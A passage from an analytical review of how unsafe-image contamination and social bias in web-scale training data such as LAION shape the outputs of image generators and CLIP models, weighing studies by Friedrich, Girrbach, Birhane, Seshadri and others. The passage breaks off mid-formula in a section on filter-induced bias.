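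The difference between 0% and 1.2% is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The researchers retrained both models with two different random seeds and tested them on 4,000 of the prompts. The clean dataset gave 15.6% both times, and the original gave 20.0% and 19.7%. They also report 25 measurements for each dataset, from five training runs, which average 17.7% for the clean dataset and 21.8% for the original. These averages are less reliable than they look, because the first row repeats the first column in both sets of results, probably through a copying error. Tripling the size of the image generator made little difference, with 16.3% for the clean dataset and 19.7% for the original.

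Two datasets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images but differed in total size. The model trained on the larger one, with 7.9 million images, generated unsafe pictures 20.6% of the time, and the model trained on the smaller one, with 1 million, did so 26.2% of the time. When unsafe images made up 1.2% of both a 7.9 million image dataset and a 1 million image dataset, the models generated unsafe pictures 20.6% and 21.5% of the time, a gap that could be chance. With the same share in a dataset of 100,000 images, the figure was clearly higher, at 23.5%, perhaps because the dataset was too small to train a good model. Overall, the share of unsafe images predicts the output much better than the number of different unsafe images does.

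But a higher share also means that the model is trained on unsafe images more often. Each training run uses 25.6 million images, whatever the size of the dataset, so a share of 1.2% means about 310,000 exposures to unsafe images, and 9.6% means about 2.5 million. To separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of exposures, Friedrich and colleagues trained on the dataset with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. This doubled the exposures, but the rate of unsafe output stayed within half a percentage point of 18.4%.

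That result weakly suggests that the share of unsafe images matters more than their repetition. The longer training exposed the model to unsafe images about as often as normal training exposed the 1.2% model, and their rates were 18.8% and 20.0%, respectively. A gap of 1.2 points can easily arise by chance when each figure comes from 4,000 pictures, and the researchers ran the longer training only once.

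In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues called filtering "scale-invariant", meaning that removing a given share of unsafe images works equally well at any dataset size above about a million images. In the November version, they claim this only for datasets of 1 million and 8 million images. The narrower claim does not cover datasets with billions of images, such as LAION-5B, which is more than 700 times larger than the larger of the two.

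### Harmless prompts and the "17-fold amplification"

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, contamination made no visible difference. The model trained on clean data generated 12 unsafe pictures, the one trained on the original dataset generated 9, and the full-size models trained at 5% and 9.6% contamination generated 10 and 5. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that people who ask for ordinary pictures won't notice the contamination. On the adversarial prompts, the same four models generated unsafe pictures 18.3%, 22.8%, 28.2% and 29.2% of the time.

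This may not hold for models trained on web captions. The 2021 audit of LAION-400M found that such captions can pair innocent words such as "Nun" with pornography, and a model that learns from these pairs could respond to a harmless request with a sexual picture. In this experiment, AI models wrote most of the captions to describe the pictures, so a harmless word would rarely have come with a pornographic image. A sample of 1,000 prompts is also too small to reveal a rise from, say, 0.5% to 0.8%, which would mean many more unsafe pictures on a popular service.

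The first version also described the 20.6% unsafe output at a contamination rate of 1.2% as "a 17-fold amplification of the input signal", but the two figures measure different things. The 1.2% is a share of training images, while the 20.6% is a share of pictures made mostly in response to requests for unsafe ones. With harmless prompts alone, 0.9% of the same model's output was unsafe, which would count as a reduction. For the clean dataset the ratio would be infinite, because 16.6% of its model's pictures were unsafe even though the dataset contained no unsafe images. The 4-point difference between 16.6% and 20.6% is a better measure of what contamination contributed.

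### What the classifiers call unsafe

The size of the effect depends on the judge:

| Judge | Clean dataset | Original dataset | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 19.3% | 22.9% | 3.6 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 9.2% | 12.0% | 2.8 |
| LlamaGuard | 9.2% | 11.0% | 1.8 |

All four judges flag more unsafe output after training on the original dataset, which is good evidence that the effect is real. LlavaGuard shows the largest difference, perhaps because it was also used to select the images for removal, and a filter should be best at reducing the kinds of image it can detect.

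LlavaGuard's definition of "unsafe" is broad. The largest category in the training data, weapons and substance abuse, made up 37.5% of the unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues stress that the definition isn't a legal one and that they neither trained nor tested on illegal material.

The effect of contamination also varied by category. The next table gives the number of unsafe images per 10,000 generated in each of the six most relevant categories. To make the larger dataset with a contamination rate of 9.6%, the researchers copied similar numbers of images from every category, so rare categories became much more common. The smaller dataset kept the original mix.

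| Category | Share of original unsafe images | 0% | 1.2% | 9.6%, original mix | 9.6%, evened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and substance abuse | 37.5% | 292 | 372 | 410 | 368 |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 271 | 454 | 573 | 507 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 498 | 547 | 681 | 711 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 239 | 320 | 454 | 388 |
| Hate | 3.2% | 57 | 45 | 62 | 121 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 23 | 18 | 38 | 60 |

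Across the seven datasets, nudity and sexual content followed the contamination rate most closely, while hate and self-harm had no clear relationship with it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs nudity in its training data to generate it well, whereas hateful content depends more on context, and perhaps on the text encoder. They therefore recommend strict filtering for nudity and sexual content, and other methods for hate and self-harm.

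The last column suggests a simpler explanation for hate and self-harm. The original dataset had only about 3,000 hateful images and 200 of self-harm, too few to have much effect. When the researchers added tens of thousands of copies, the model generated about twice as many hateful pictures as the one trained on clean data, and nearly three times as many of self-harm. Filtering out these categories might make little difference in most datasets because they contain so few such images.

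### Picture quality and later training

Removing the unsafe images did not make the generated pictures measurably worse. FID, a standard measure, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower scores are better. The score was 28.1 for the clean dataset, 27.9 for the original, and 28.0 and 27.7 for the full-size datasets with rates of 5% and 9.6%. Scores for how well pictures matched their captions and how much people would probably like them also hardly changed.

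These are averages over many ordinary subjects, after a filter that removed 1.2% of the data. Stability AI had worse results when it filtered adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter within weeks. An average score can miss a loss like this because it affects one kind of subject.

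Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with all seven models, using about 3,100 images that all four judges had labelled safe. Unsafe output rose by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points in every model. In the model trained on clean data, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is higher than the 20.6% from the model trained on the original dataset before its extra training. The clean model remained the safest of the seven, but its lead over the full-size model with a rate of 9.6% shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

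The researchers suspect that the extra training made the pictures more realistic, so the classifiers recognised more of them as unsafe. This is plausible but untested. Flawed pictures can also raise the rate. When the researchers repeated the full extra training on a model with a different text encoder, it degraded the pictures so badly that LlavaGuard flagged them as unsafe because of their flaws. Flaws may also have raised the rate for unfinished models. When the models trained on clean data were a quarter of the way through pretraining, LlavaGuard flagged about 30% of their pictures, around twice the final rate. However, a much shorter version of the extra training produced the same rise of 8.7 points, so damage from overlong training probably doesn't explain the rise.

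### The unsafe output that remains

The model trained on the clean dataset still produced 16.6% unsafe output, which is more than contamination added at any rate the researchers tested. Friedrich and colleagues at first blamed the text encoder, which other developers had trained on text from the web. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder tuned to suppress unsafe concepts, lowered the remaining unsafe output to 9.6%, compared with 14.7% for ordinary CLIP.

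This shows that the encoder affects the unsafe output, but not that it is the source. SafeCLIP might make the model worse at following unsafe requests that it could otherwise fulfil. In the November version, the researchers tested the encoder more directly. They calculated the average difference between the encoder's outputs for safe and unsafe prompts, then removed that difference during generation. This didn't reduce the unsafe output. An encoder could store the same information in a more complicated way, but the researchers no longer present the encoder as the main explanation.

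Another possibility is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe training images. To check, the researchers built a stricter dataset from the 6.7 million images that all four judges rated safe. The model trained on it still generated unsafe images 13.6% of the time. Images that LlavaGuard missed may therefore account for about 3 of the 16.6 points. The share could be smaller, because when both datasets were limited to 769,000 images, the stricter filter lowered the rate only from 15.3% to 13.8%.

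The researchers also replaced the AI-generated training images with 1.5 million real ones from the web, filtered with LlavaGuard. The share of unsafe outputs rose to 23.1%, so the effect isn't limited to AI-generated training data. The reason for the increase is unclear because the real images also had different subjects and captions. This was the study's only test on real photographs, and it included no contaminated version, so the effect of raising the contamination rate in real web data remains unmeasured.

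Few prompts make the clean model generate an unsafe image every time. Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 prompts 16 times each and found that 57% never produced an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did, and 2% always did. Someone who wants an unsafe image can often get one by repeating the prompt.

### Combining what a model has learned separately

Friedrich and colleagues' current explanation is that the image generator can combine individually safe elements into an unsafe picture. For example, a model may have learned about knives from images of kitchens, red liquid from images of paint, and people lying on the ground from images of picnics. A user who asks for all three in one picture may get a result that LlavaGuard classifies as violent, even if no training image was violent.

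Experiments with simple shapes show that image generators can make such combinations. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on some of the eight combinations of shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The models learned to draw combinations they had never seen. This ability appeared quite suddenly during training, because a picture is right only if all three features are right. A model that gets each feature right half the time gets the whole picture right 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. When it gets each feature right 90% of the time, it gets the whole picture right 73% of the time.

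Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured the limits of this ability. In one experiment, they trained models on only 11 of the 32 possible combinations of four shapes and eight colours. On the other 21, the models drew the right shape 93% of the time and the right colour 94% of the time. Models trained on three quarters of the combinations made no mistakes. For a fixed total number of images, training on more combinations helped, but training on more examples of each combination did not.

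The models were much worse at going beyond what they had seen. After learning to draw circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they succeeded up to about 24 pixels and failed from 27. They also failed at some new combinations. When asked for a certain number of a certain shape, they rarely got the shape right if they hadn't seen that pairing before.

If large generators behave similarly, these results would explain why filtering nudity out of the training data clearly reduces it in generated images but doesn't eliminate it. A model trained without images of certain body parts can't easily generate them, but it can combine bare skin, poses and settings from harmless photographs. The results would also mean that varied training data, which makes a model more useful, makes unsafe combinations easier to generate. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models,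 and Friedrich and colleagues reached their explanation mainly by ruling out alternatives. Nobody has yet traced a particular unsafe picture to the safe images it came from.

Black Forest Labs warns that users can combine lawful features into an unlawful image. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) concluded that current methods of filtering a concept out of training data give limited protection to models that users cannot download and none to models that they can. It also concluded that this filtering makes models less general.

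### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Before the controlled experiment, the best-known evidence on filtering came from successive versions of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI and its partners trained the first version, in 2022, on LAION data without removing most of the pornography. Stability AI used LAION's NSFW filter for version 2.0, released that November, and loosened the filter for version 2.1 in December. It released the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) in July 2023 but didn't state in the technical report whether it had filtered the training data for sexual content.

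Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, compared how people used the three generations. They searched for pictures on Civitai using three terms for nudity and sexual content, and counted the models there that users had adapted from each generation and tagged as NSFW. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, tested the original models. They chose 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, generated ten pictures per prompt with each model, and used Stable Diffusion's safety checker to judge them.

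| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of sexual images | little | yes, looser in 2.1 | undisclosed |
| NSFW search results on Civitai | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 300,000 |
| Adapted models tagged NSFW | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| NSFW models for each other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Unsafe output in Wu and colleagues' test | 20.9% (version 1.5) | 14.4% (version 2.1) | 11.3% |

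Filtering may not explain all of the collapse in NSFW use after version 1.x, because version 2.x was unpopular for every purpose. The ratios in the table imply that Civitai had about 76,000 other models based on version 1.x and about 900 based on 2.x. NSFW models became about 200 times rarer and other models about 80 times rarer. Filtering may also have caused some of the general unpopularity, since users complained about both the missing nudity and the poor pictures of people. The counts can't separate filtering's direct effect on NSFW use from the effect of this general unpopularity.

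Stability AI changed the text encoder as well as the data, replacing the version 1 encoder with a new one called OpenCLIP, according to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Friedrich and colleagues found that changing the encoder alone can alter unsafe output by several percentage points, so the filter may not account for all of the fall from 20.9% to 14.4%.

Wu and colleagues found that unsafe output fell again with SDXL and speculated that Stability AI had filtered the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues found that NSFW use returned and inferred that the company had gone back to training on sexual images. Both findings could be right, because Wu and colleagues measured what the original model generates, while Kamachee and colleagues measured what people do with it, often after training it further. SDXL's image generator also has about three times as many parameters as its predecessors',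 which could have attracted users of every kind. Without knowing what was in the training data, nobody can use SDXL as evidence for or against filtering.

Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model or in users' preferences may explain part of the pattern. Isolating the filter's effect would require a controlled comparison like the one Friedrich and colleagues ran on their own model.

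Friedrich and colleagues also tested public models released since 2022 and found that newer ones tended to generate more unsafe pictures, the opposite of the trend that Wu and colleagues saw within Stable Diffusion. The share involving nudity stayed fairly flat, while the share involving self-harm rose. This could be because developers filtered sexual images more carefully than other kinds. But the models also differ in size, realism and how closely they follow a prompt, and few developers have disclosed what they removed from the data.

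## How bias in the data reaches the model

Images that no safety filter would remove also affect which people a model learns to recognise and which words it associates with them. "Bias" here covers at least three separate problems. Representation bias means some groups appear in the data more often than others. Association bias means the data links a group with a role, trait or theme more often than the group's frequency would predict. Unequal accuracy means the finished model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

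Each can occur without the others. Suppose a bicycle company collects 1,000 portraits, some of them captioned "mechanic", and trains a model to pick out the mechanics. The table gives three invented versions of its dataset, with the figure for men before the figure for women:

| Men / women | Representation bias only | Association bias only | Unequal accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pictured | 800 / 200 | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
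| Mechanics | 80 / 20 | 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 |
| Mechanics as a share of the group | 10% / 10% | 18% / 2% | 10% / 10% |
| Portraits the model gets right | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 95% / 80% |

In the first version, four in five mechanics are men, but so are four in five people overall, so the word "mechanic" doesn't help predict gender. In the second, men and women are equally common, but a mechanic is nine times as likely to be a man as a woman. In the third, the counts for men and women match exactly, yet the model makes four times as many mistakes about women, perhaps because their portraits are blurrier.

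Real datasets usually combine these problems. A model that has seen few women will often be worse at recognising them. The best-known case of unequal accuracy comes from Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of three commercial classifiers, in which error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but stayed below 0.8% for lighter-skinned men (recounted in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024). Gadre and colleagues found a different weakness in the models they trained on filtered CommonPool data, which mistook 20.7% of Black men, 19.3% of East Asian men and 17% of Southeast Asian men for women. They had blurred the faces in the training images, which may have made this worse.

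### Labelling 200 million people

Earlier studies of who appears in LAION's data covered only samples, particular occupations or captions. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in their entire copy of LAION-400M. A detection program drew about 277 million boxes, each around something it classified as a person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. That left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images. A human annotator checked 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them.

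To label the boxes, Girrbach and colleagues first gave 3 million of them to three multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Each model labelled the person as "female", "male", "mixed" (for several people) or "unclear". The researchers kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and used them to train a faster classifier to label the rest. For race and ethnicity, they began with captions that mentioned countries or other terms associated with seven groups, to get enough examples of the rarer groups. They then took similar steps.

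The labels record how a person looks to others, not how that person identifies. Two people labelled 648 images by hand. They sometimes chose "mixed" or "unclear" where the classifier had chosen "male" or "female", but neither ever chose the opposite gender. The race labels were far less certain. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 between the classifier and the two people, and only 0.65 between the two people themselves.

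About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. White people made up 28%, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes gave no clear clue to race, so White people were the majority of those with a race label. Only 17% of the images showed both men and women, which makes it easier for a model to connect words with one gender, because "mechanic" could refer to either person in a picture of a man and a woman.

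In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) audited the cleaned LAION-5B with different tools and found the same imbalances. They sampled about a million links, could download 46% of the pictures, and found 79,902 faces large enough to classify. One classifier labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and another labelled more than 70% as male. Both labelled 50% to 60% as White. The part of the dataset with non-English text was slightly more varied by race than the English part, but even more male.

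The two classifiers' results differ by far more than the sampling error of about half a percentage point, so the direction of the gender gap is much more certain than its size. Measured bias also depends on the standard of comparison. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared each racial group with an equal share of about 16%, so a dataset that exactly matched the world's population would also count as biased.

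### Crime words, sentiment and facial expressions

Girrbach and colleagues then looked for association bias. They searched the captions for 63 crime words, which they adapted from a list of stereotype-related words in Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues' *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024). For each group they calculated

Δ = (share among crime-related captions − share overall) / share overall

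If a group makes up 2% of the people overall and 3% of those with crime-related captions, Δ is 0.5, or +50%.

| Group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Men make up about 55% of the boxes labelled male or female. If that is the baseline, a 57% increase brings them to about 86% of the people with crime-related captions. The share of Middle Eastern people triples, but they remain a minority in these pictures because they are a small group in LAION-400M.

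The count covers captions that contain a crime word, whether or not the picture shows a criminal. A man in a photograph captioned with "arrest" might be the suspect, the police officer or a lawyer, and the list includes words with innocent uses, such as "battery" and "warrant". The figures therefore don't reliably describe how the web portrays each group. The training data could still bias CLIP, because it matches whole captions with whole pictures and would also connect the officer's appearance with the word.

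The figure for Middle Eastern people is also uncertain because the classifier learned this category from pictures whose captions mentioned the region, and many of those may have been news photographs. The classifier could therefore be more likely to label someone as Middle Eastern in a war scene than at a wedding, which would exaggerate the connection with crime.

The wording of captions also differed between groups. Girrbach and colleagues used a program to score captions from negative to positive. Excluding neutral captions, 33% were negative for pictures of men and 21% for pictures of women. Middle Eastern people had the highest share of negative captions of any racial group, at 40%. The researchers also had a model describe each person and looked for themes that were unusually common in each group. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, and markets and food for Southeast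 Asian people. Many of the themes for White people were general, such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which Girrbach and colleagues take as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured how strongly demographic groups are associated with facial expressions in LAION. Their score is 0 when a group and an expression coincide as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they coincide as often as possible. It was 0.42 for men and anger, and 0.19 for women and happiness. The program that recognised the expressions is right only 66% of the time on its own test set. It might label men's neutral faces as angry more often than women's, in which case some of the association would come from the program and not from LAION.

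### Comparing the captions with the models

To test whether models pick up such associations, Girrbach and colleagues compared two numbers for each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The first, which describes the data, is the percentage of women among pictures that have the word in the caption and show only women or only men. The second describes a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M:

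d(c) = (mean of cos(x, c) over pictures x of women − mean of cos(y, c) over pictures y of men) / standard deviation of cos(w, c) over all the pictures w

Here c is the word's embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity that CLIP filtering also uses. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the similarities vary, puts all the words on one scale. Suppose "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.25 with the pictures of women and 0.23 with those of men, and the standard deviation is 0.02. Then d is 1, which means the model connects the word more with women than with men. A negative d would mean the opposite.

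The researchers plotted one number against the other and fitted a straight line. They judged the fit by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line's predictions) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 if the line predicts the model's score for every word exactly, and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. It was 0.71 when the pictures used to calculate d came from LAION-400M, and 0.64 and 0.57 with pictures from two other collections. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

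For Stable Diffusion, Girrbach and colleagues aimed to generate 100 images of a single person for each word, then counted how many showed women. A linear fit between gender bias in the training data and in the images gave an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Nonlinear fits raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers conclude that the data linearly predicts 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias.

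A high R² means that if captions connect "sailor" with men more than they do "client", the model usually does too. It does not measure how much of the bias would disappear if someone balanced the data. Suppose women appear in 60% of a dataset's pictures of clients, 40% of its pictures of engineers and 20% of its pictures of sailors, and a generator shows women in 30%, 20% and 10% of its pictures. A straight line predicts these results perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the generator shows women only half as often as the dataset does.

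The result is also a correlation. For CLIP, a causal link is easy to believe, since models trained only on LAION-400M could only have learned what a sailor looks like from that dataset. But the count of men and women may partly be a proxy for other patterns, such as words that often appear near "sailor" and are themselves associated with men. The causal link is less clear for Stable Diffusion, because its makers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues expected to resemble LAION-400M, and its text encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private.

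Another weakness is that the labelling models also learned from web data. If a model labels people in nurse's uniforms as women because of the uniform, its labels will match CLIP's stereotypes too closely and inflate R². Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their classifier relied on clothes when most of a person was hidden. The manual check suggests that this affects few of the gender labels.

For race, the comparison was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The study therefore shows that captions connect Black and Middle Eastern people with crime, but not how much of this bias reaches the models. Hamidieh and colleagues instead started with harmful stereotypes they had found in CLIP. They took some examples and found the same stereotypes in a large dataset used to train CLIP models.

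### Sexualised associations

Sexual objectification means treating someone as a body instead of a person with thoughts and feelings. In 2023, Robert Wolfe, Yiwei Yang and two colleagues found evidence of this bias in nine CLIP models trained on web crawls, according to *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024).

The 2021 audit of LAION-400M found that searches for words such as "Desi" and "Latina" returned pornography. A generator trained on such data could respond with nudity to a neutral request that only mentions a woman's nationality.

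Bias affects gay people as well as women. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Janghorbani and de Melo in which a CLIP model associated pictures representing homosexuality with words such as "vulgar" and pictures representing heterosexuality with words such as "blissful".

Some emphasis on women's looks would remain even if pornography were removed. In the cleaned LAION-5B, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found more women than expected among people in their twenties and more men than expected among older people. A model can learn to associate women with youth from these pictures even if none of them is explicit.

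### Whether more data makes bias worse

A larger dataset might dilute prejudice or reinforce it. Birhane and colleagues tested this in 2024 with models of the same design, some trained on LAION-400M and others on the 2 billion pairs of LAION-2B-en. They used portraits of 597 people who had consented to take part in research and stated their own race and gender. Everyone wore the same grey T-shirt and kept a neutral expression. Each model assigned each portrait one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person".

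Hardly any model chose an animal. "Criminal" was common, and the effect of more data on it depended on the size of the model. The table gives the share of portraits labelled "criminal" by a smaller and a larger design, ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14:

| Group | Smaller model, 400 million pairs | Smaller model, 2 billion | Larger model, 400 million | Larger model, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
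| Latino men | 84% | 38% | 2% | 71% |
| White men | 63% | 27% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian men | 42% | 10% | 0% | 29% |
| Black women | 44% | 33% | 21% | 41% |
| Latina women | 21% | 14% | 4% | 39% |
| White women | 13% | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Asian women | 7% | 2% | 0% | 7% |

Birhane and colleagues emphasise the rises of 65 and 69 percentage points for Black and Latino men in the larger model, but the figure for White men also rose, by 53 points. The fall in the smaller models shows that the rise is not a general effect of more data. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, an earlier paper from 2023, had also found a sharp rise for Black faces, alongside a gain of 1.5 points in ImageNet accuracy.

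Much of the change was from one insult to another. With the larger dataset, the larger model labelled Black men "criminal" more often, but its "suspicious person" labels for them fell by about 65 points and "human being" hardly changed. Results for Latino men were similar. White women fared worse overall, because "human being" fell by 56 points and both insults became more common. For Asian men, the results improved, and "human being" rose by 50 points. "Criminal" is arguably the worse insult, but counting only that label makes the effect of the larger dataset look more uniform than it was.

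Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of labels or wording could reverse their results, and that the training runs may also have differed in length and batch size. LAION had also loosened its CLIP threshold for the larger dataset. The rise in "criminal" labels comes from a single large model design.

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared the two LAION datasets again, using two model sizes and two other sets of pictures. It tested whether models associated people with crime, coldness or a lack of competence and drive. Its main measure is the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group as criminal and 8% of another, the gap is (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.5. The measure becomes unstable when a label is rare, because a difference between 0.1% and 0.3% counts as a gap of 2.

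They conclude that every measure of bias got worse with more data, but in the 24 comparisons they report, bias got worse in 14 and better in 10. The clearest support for their conclusion is that the larger model's racial gap in crime labels rose from 2.76 to 4.02 on one set of pictures and from 2.18 to 4.64 on the other. Even so, that model gave crime labels to only 3% of the faces in the first set, far below the 77% in the test with eight labels.

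Ghate and colleagues gave 26 tests to 131 CLIP models trained on datasets of 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs. The tests measured whether a model associates one group more than another with pleasant words or pictures. The choice of dataset predicted the scores, but the number of pairs, the number of parameters and the model's design did not. This contradicts Berg and colleagues' earlier study of nine CLIP models, which found less bias in models trained on larger datasets.

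Models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person", had the lowest scores. Models trained on LAION data scored 0.33 higher on average, on a scale like that of d above, and models trained on some heavily filtered datasets scored higher still. Some of the tests behind these averages are not about people. They compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, so a model can also score higher because it has learned that most people prefer flowers to insects.

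Dataset size may matter more for subtle judgements. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the impressions people form from a stranger's face, such as whether someone looks trustworthy. The larger the dataset a model was trained on, the more closely the structure of its impressions matched that of human impressions. One would expect this if more data helps a model learn whatever the captions contain, including prejudices too faint to show up in a small sample.

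More varied sources don't reliably reduce bias either. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025), Al Sahili and colleagues tested four multilingual CLIP models and found evidence against the idea that covering more languages reduces bias. On present evidence, a developer can't predict a model's bias from the size of its dataset. The racial gap in crime labels is a reason to test large models trained on LAION-2B-en with particular care.

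### Amplified bias or different wording

Even if a model gets its bias from the data, it might make that bias stronger. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined this for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. They used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures per occupation and prompt. For comparison, they took 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned it. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

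A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated pictures, those shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. A averaged 12.57 points across occupations and prompts, so the model seemed to make the imbalance considerably worse.

Seshadri and colleagues then noticed that captions and prompts differ. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics contained a word for their gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt that doesn't specify the mechanic's gender therefore resembles the captions without gender words, where most of the mechanics are men. The same word can also have different meanings in captions and prompts. "President" in a caption is often the head of a company or an association, but the model usually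 draws a head of state.

The researchers repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without words for gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

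The last figure is low partly because many captions state the person's gender, and the model followed those captions about 98% of the time, leaving little room for amplification. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. The researchers also left out occupations that leaned male in the training pictures and female in the generated ones, or the reverse.

Seshadri and colleagues argue convincingly that most of the apparent amplification comes from wording. Some remains even with both restrictions, because the average was still clearly above zero for two of the four prompts, one asking for a portrait and the other for a person at work. Wording of this kind can even reverse the result. Attorneys were mostly men when the prompt asked for "a portrait photo" but mostly women when it showed them "at work". A bias measurement that uses a single prompt may therefore reflect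 the prompt's wording rather than the generator's bias.

The strong correlation that Girrbach and colleagues found can't settle whether models amplify the bias in their data, because R² stays the same if a model doubles every imbalance. Apparent amplification may arise because prompts resemble an especially unbalanced part of the data. That explanation doesn't help someone who asks for an engineer and gets men in nine of ten pictures, but it does suggest a different remedy. Developers could rewrite training captions in the style of real requests, as Seshadri and colleagues recommend, whereas they would need to change how the model learns if it were adding bias itself.

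### Training without captions

Captions carry much of the association bias, so a model trained without them might be fairer. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) reported that models trained this way were fairer. Its authors, most of whom worked at Meta, trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram pictures from outside the European Union, without captions or filtering. A sample of 10 million of the pictures included pictures from 192 countries.

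The training program makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it in different ways. It assigns each version to a mixture of visual categories, which it develops during training, and trains the model to predict one version's mixture from the other version. A close-up of a bicycle's wheel and a view of its frame should end up in similar categories, though the training doesn't use the word "bicycle".

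Goyal and colleagues found their model fairer, less biased and less harmful than models trained with labels or on ImageNet. This contradicts the common assumption that uncurated data must produce a worse model, but it does not show that captions cause bias. In their headline claim, they did not compare their model with one trained on captions, such as CLIP, and their model also differed from the others in size, training method and source of pictures. Instagram is also not a random sample of the web. Users choose what to post and the company removes most nudity, so "uncurated" here means only that the researchers did no further selection.

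Captions probably explain part of the difference. A model that has never seen the word "criminal" can't connect it with a face, and the words in captions predicted CLIP's gender bias well. But a model can also learn associations from pictures alone. If most kitchens in the data contain women, it can learn to expect the two together. Birhane and colleagues cite research that found racial and gender biases in image models trained without labels. Developers who want users to be able to type requests also have to add labels or captions at some point, and these can bring the associations back.

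A fair test would be to train two models on the same pictures, one with the captions and one without, and then teach both the same set of words from the same small, balanced collection. If the model trained with captions associated certain faces with crime more strongly than the other model did, the captions would be the likely cause. If the two were equally biased, the pictures would be the more likely cause.

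## How filtering changes who is represented

Web data usually passes through several filters before a model trains on it, and filters rarely remove the same share of every group's pictures. Filter-induced bias is a change, caused by filtering, in who appears in a dataset or in the words and scenes that go with them. Auditors look for it by comparing pass rates, the share of each group's data that the filter keeps.

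With a safety filter, a gap can come from more explicit pictures of a group or from more mistakes about its harmless ones. The share of a group's pictures that the filter removes is

removed = e × r + (1 − e) × f

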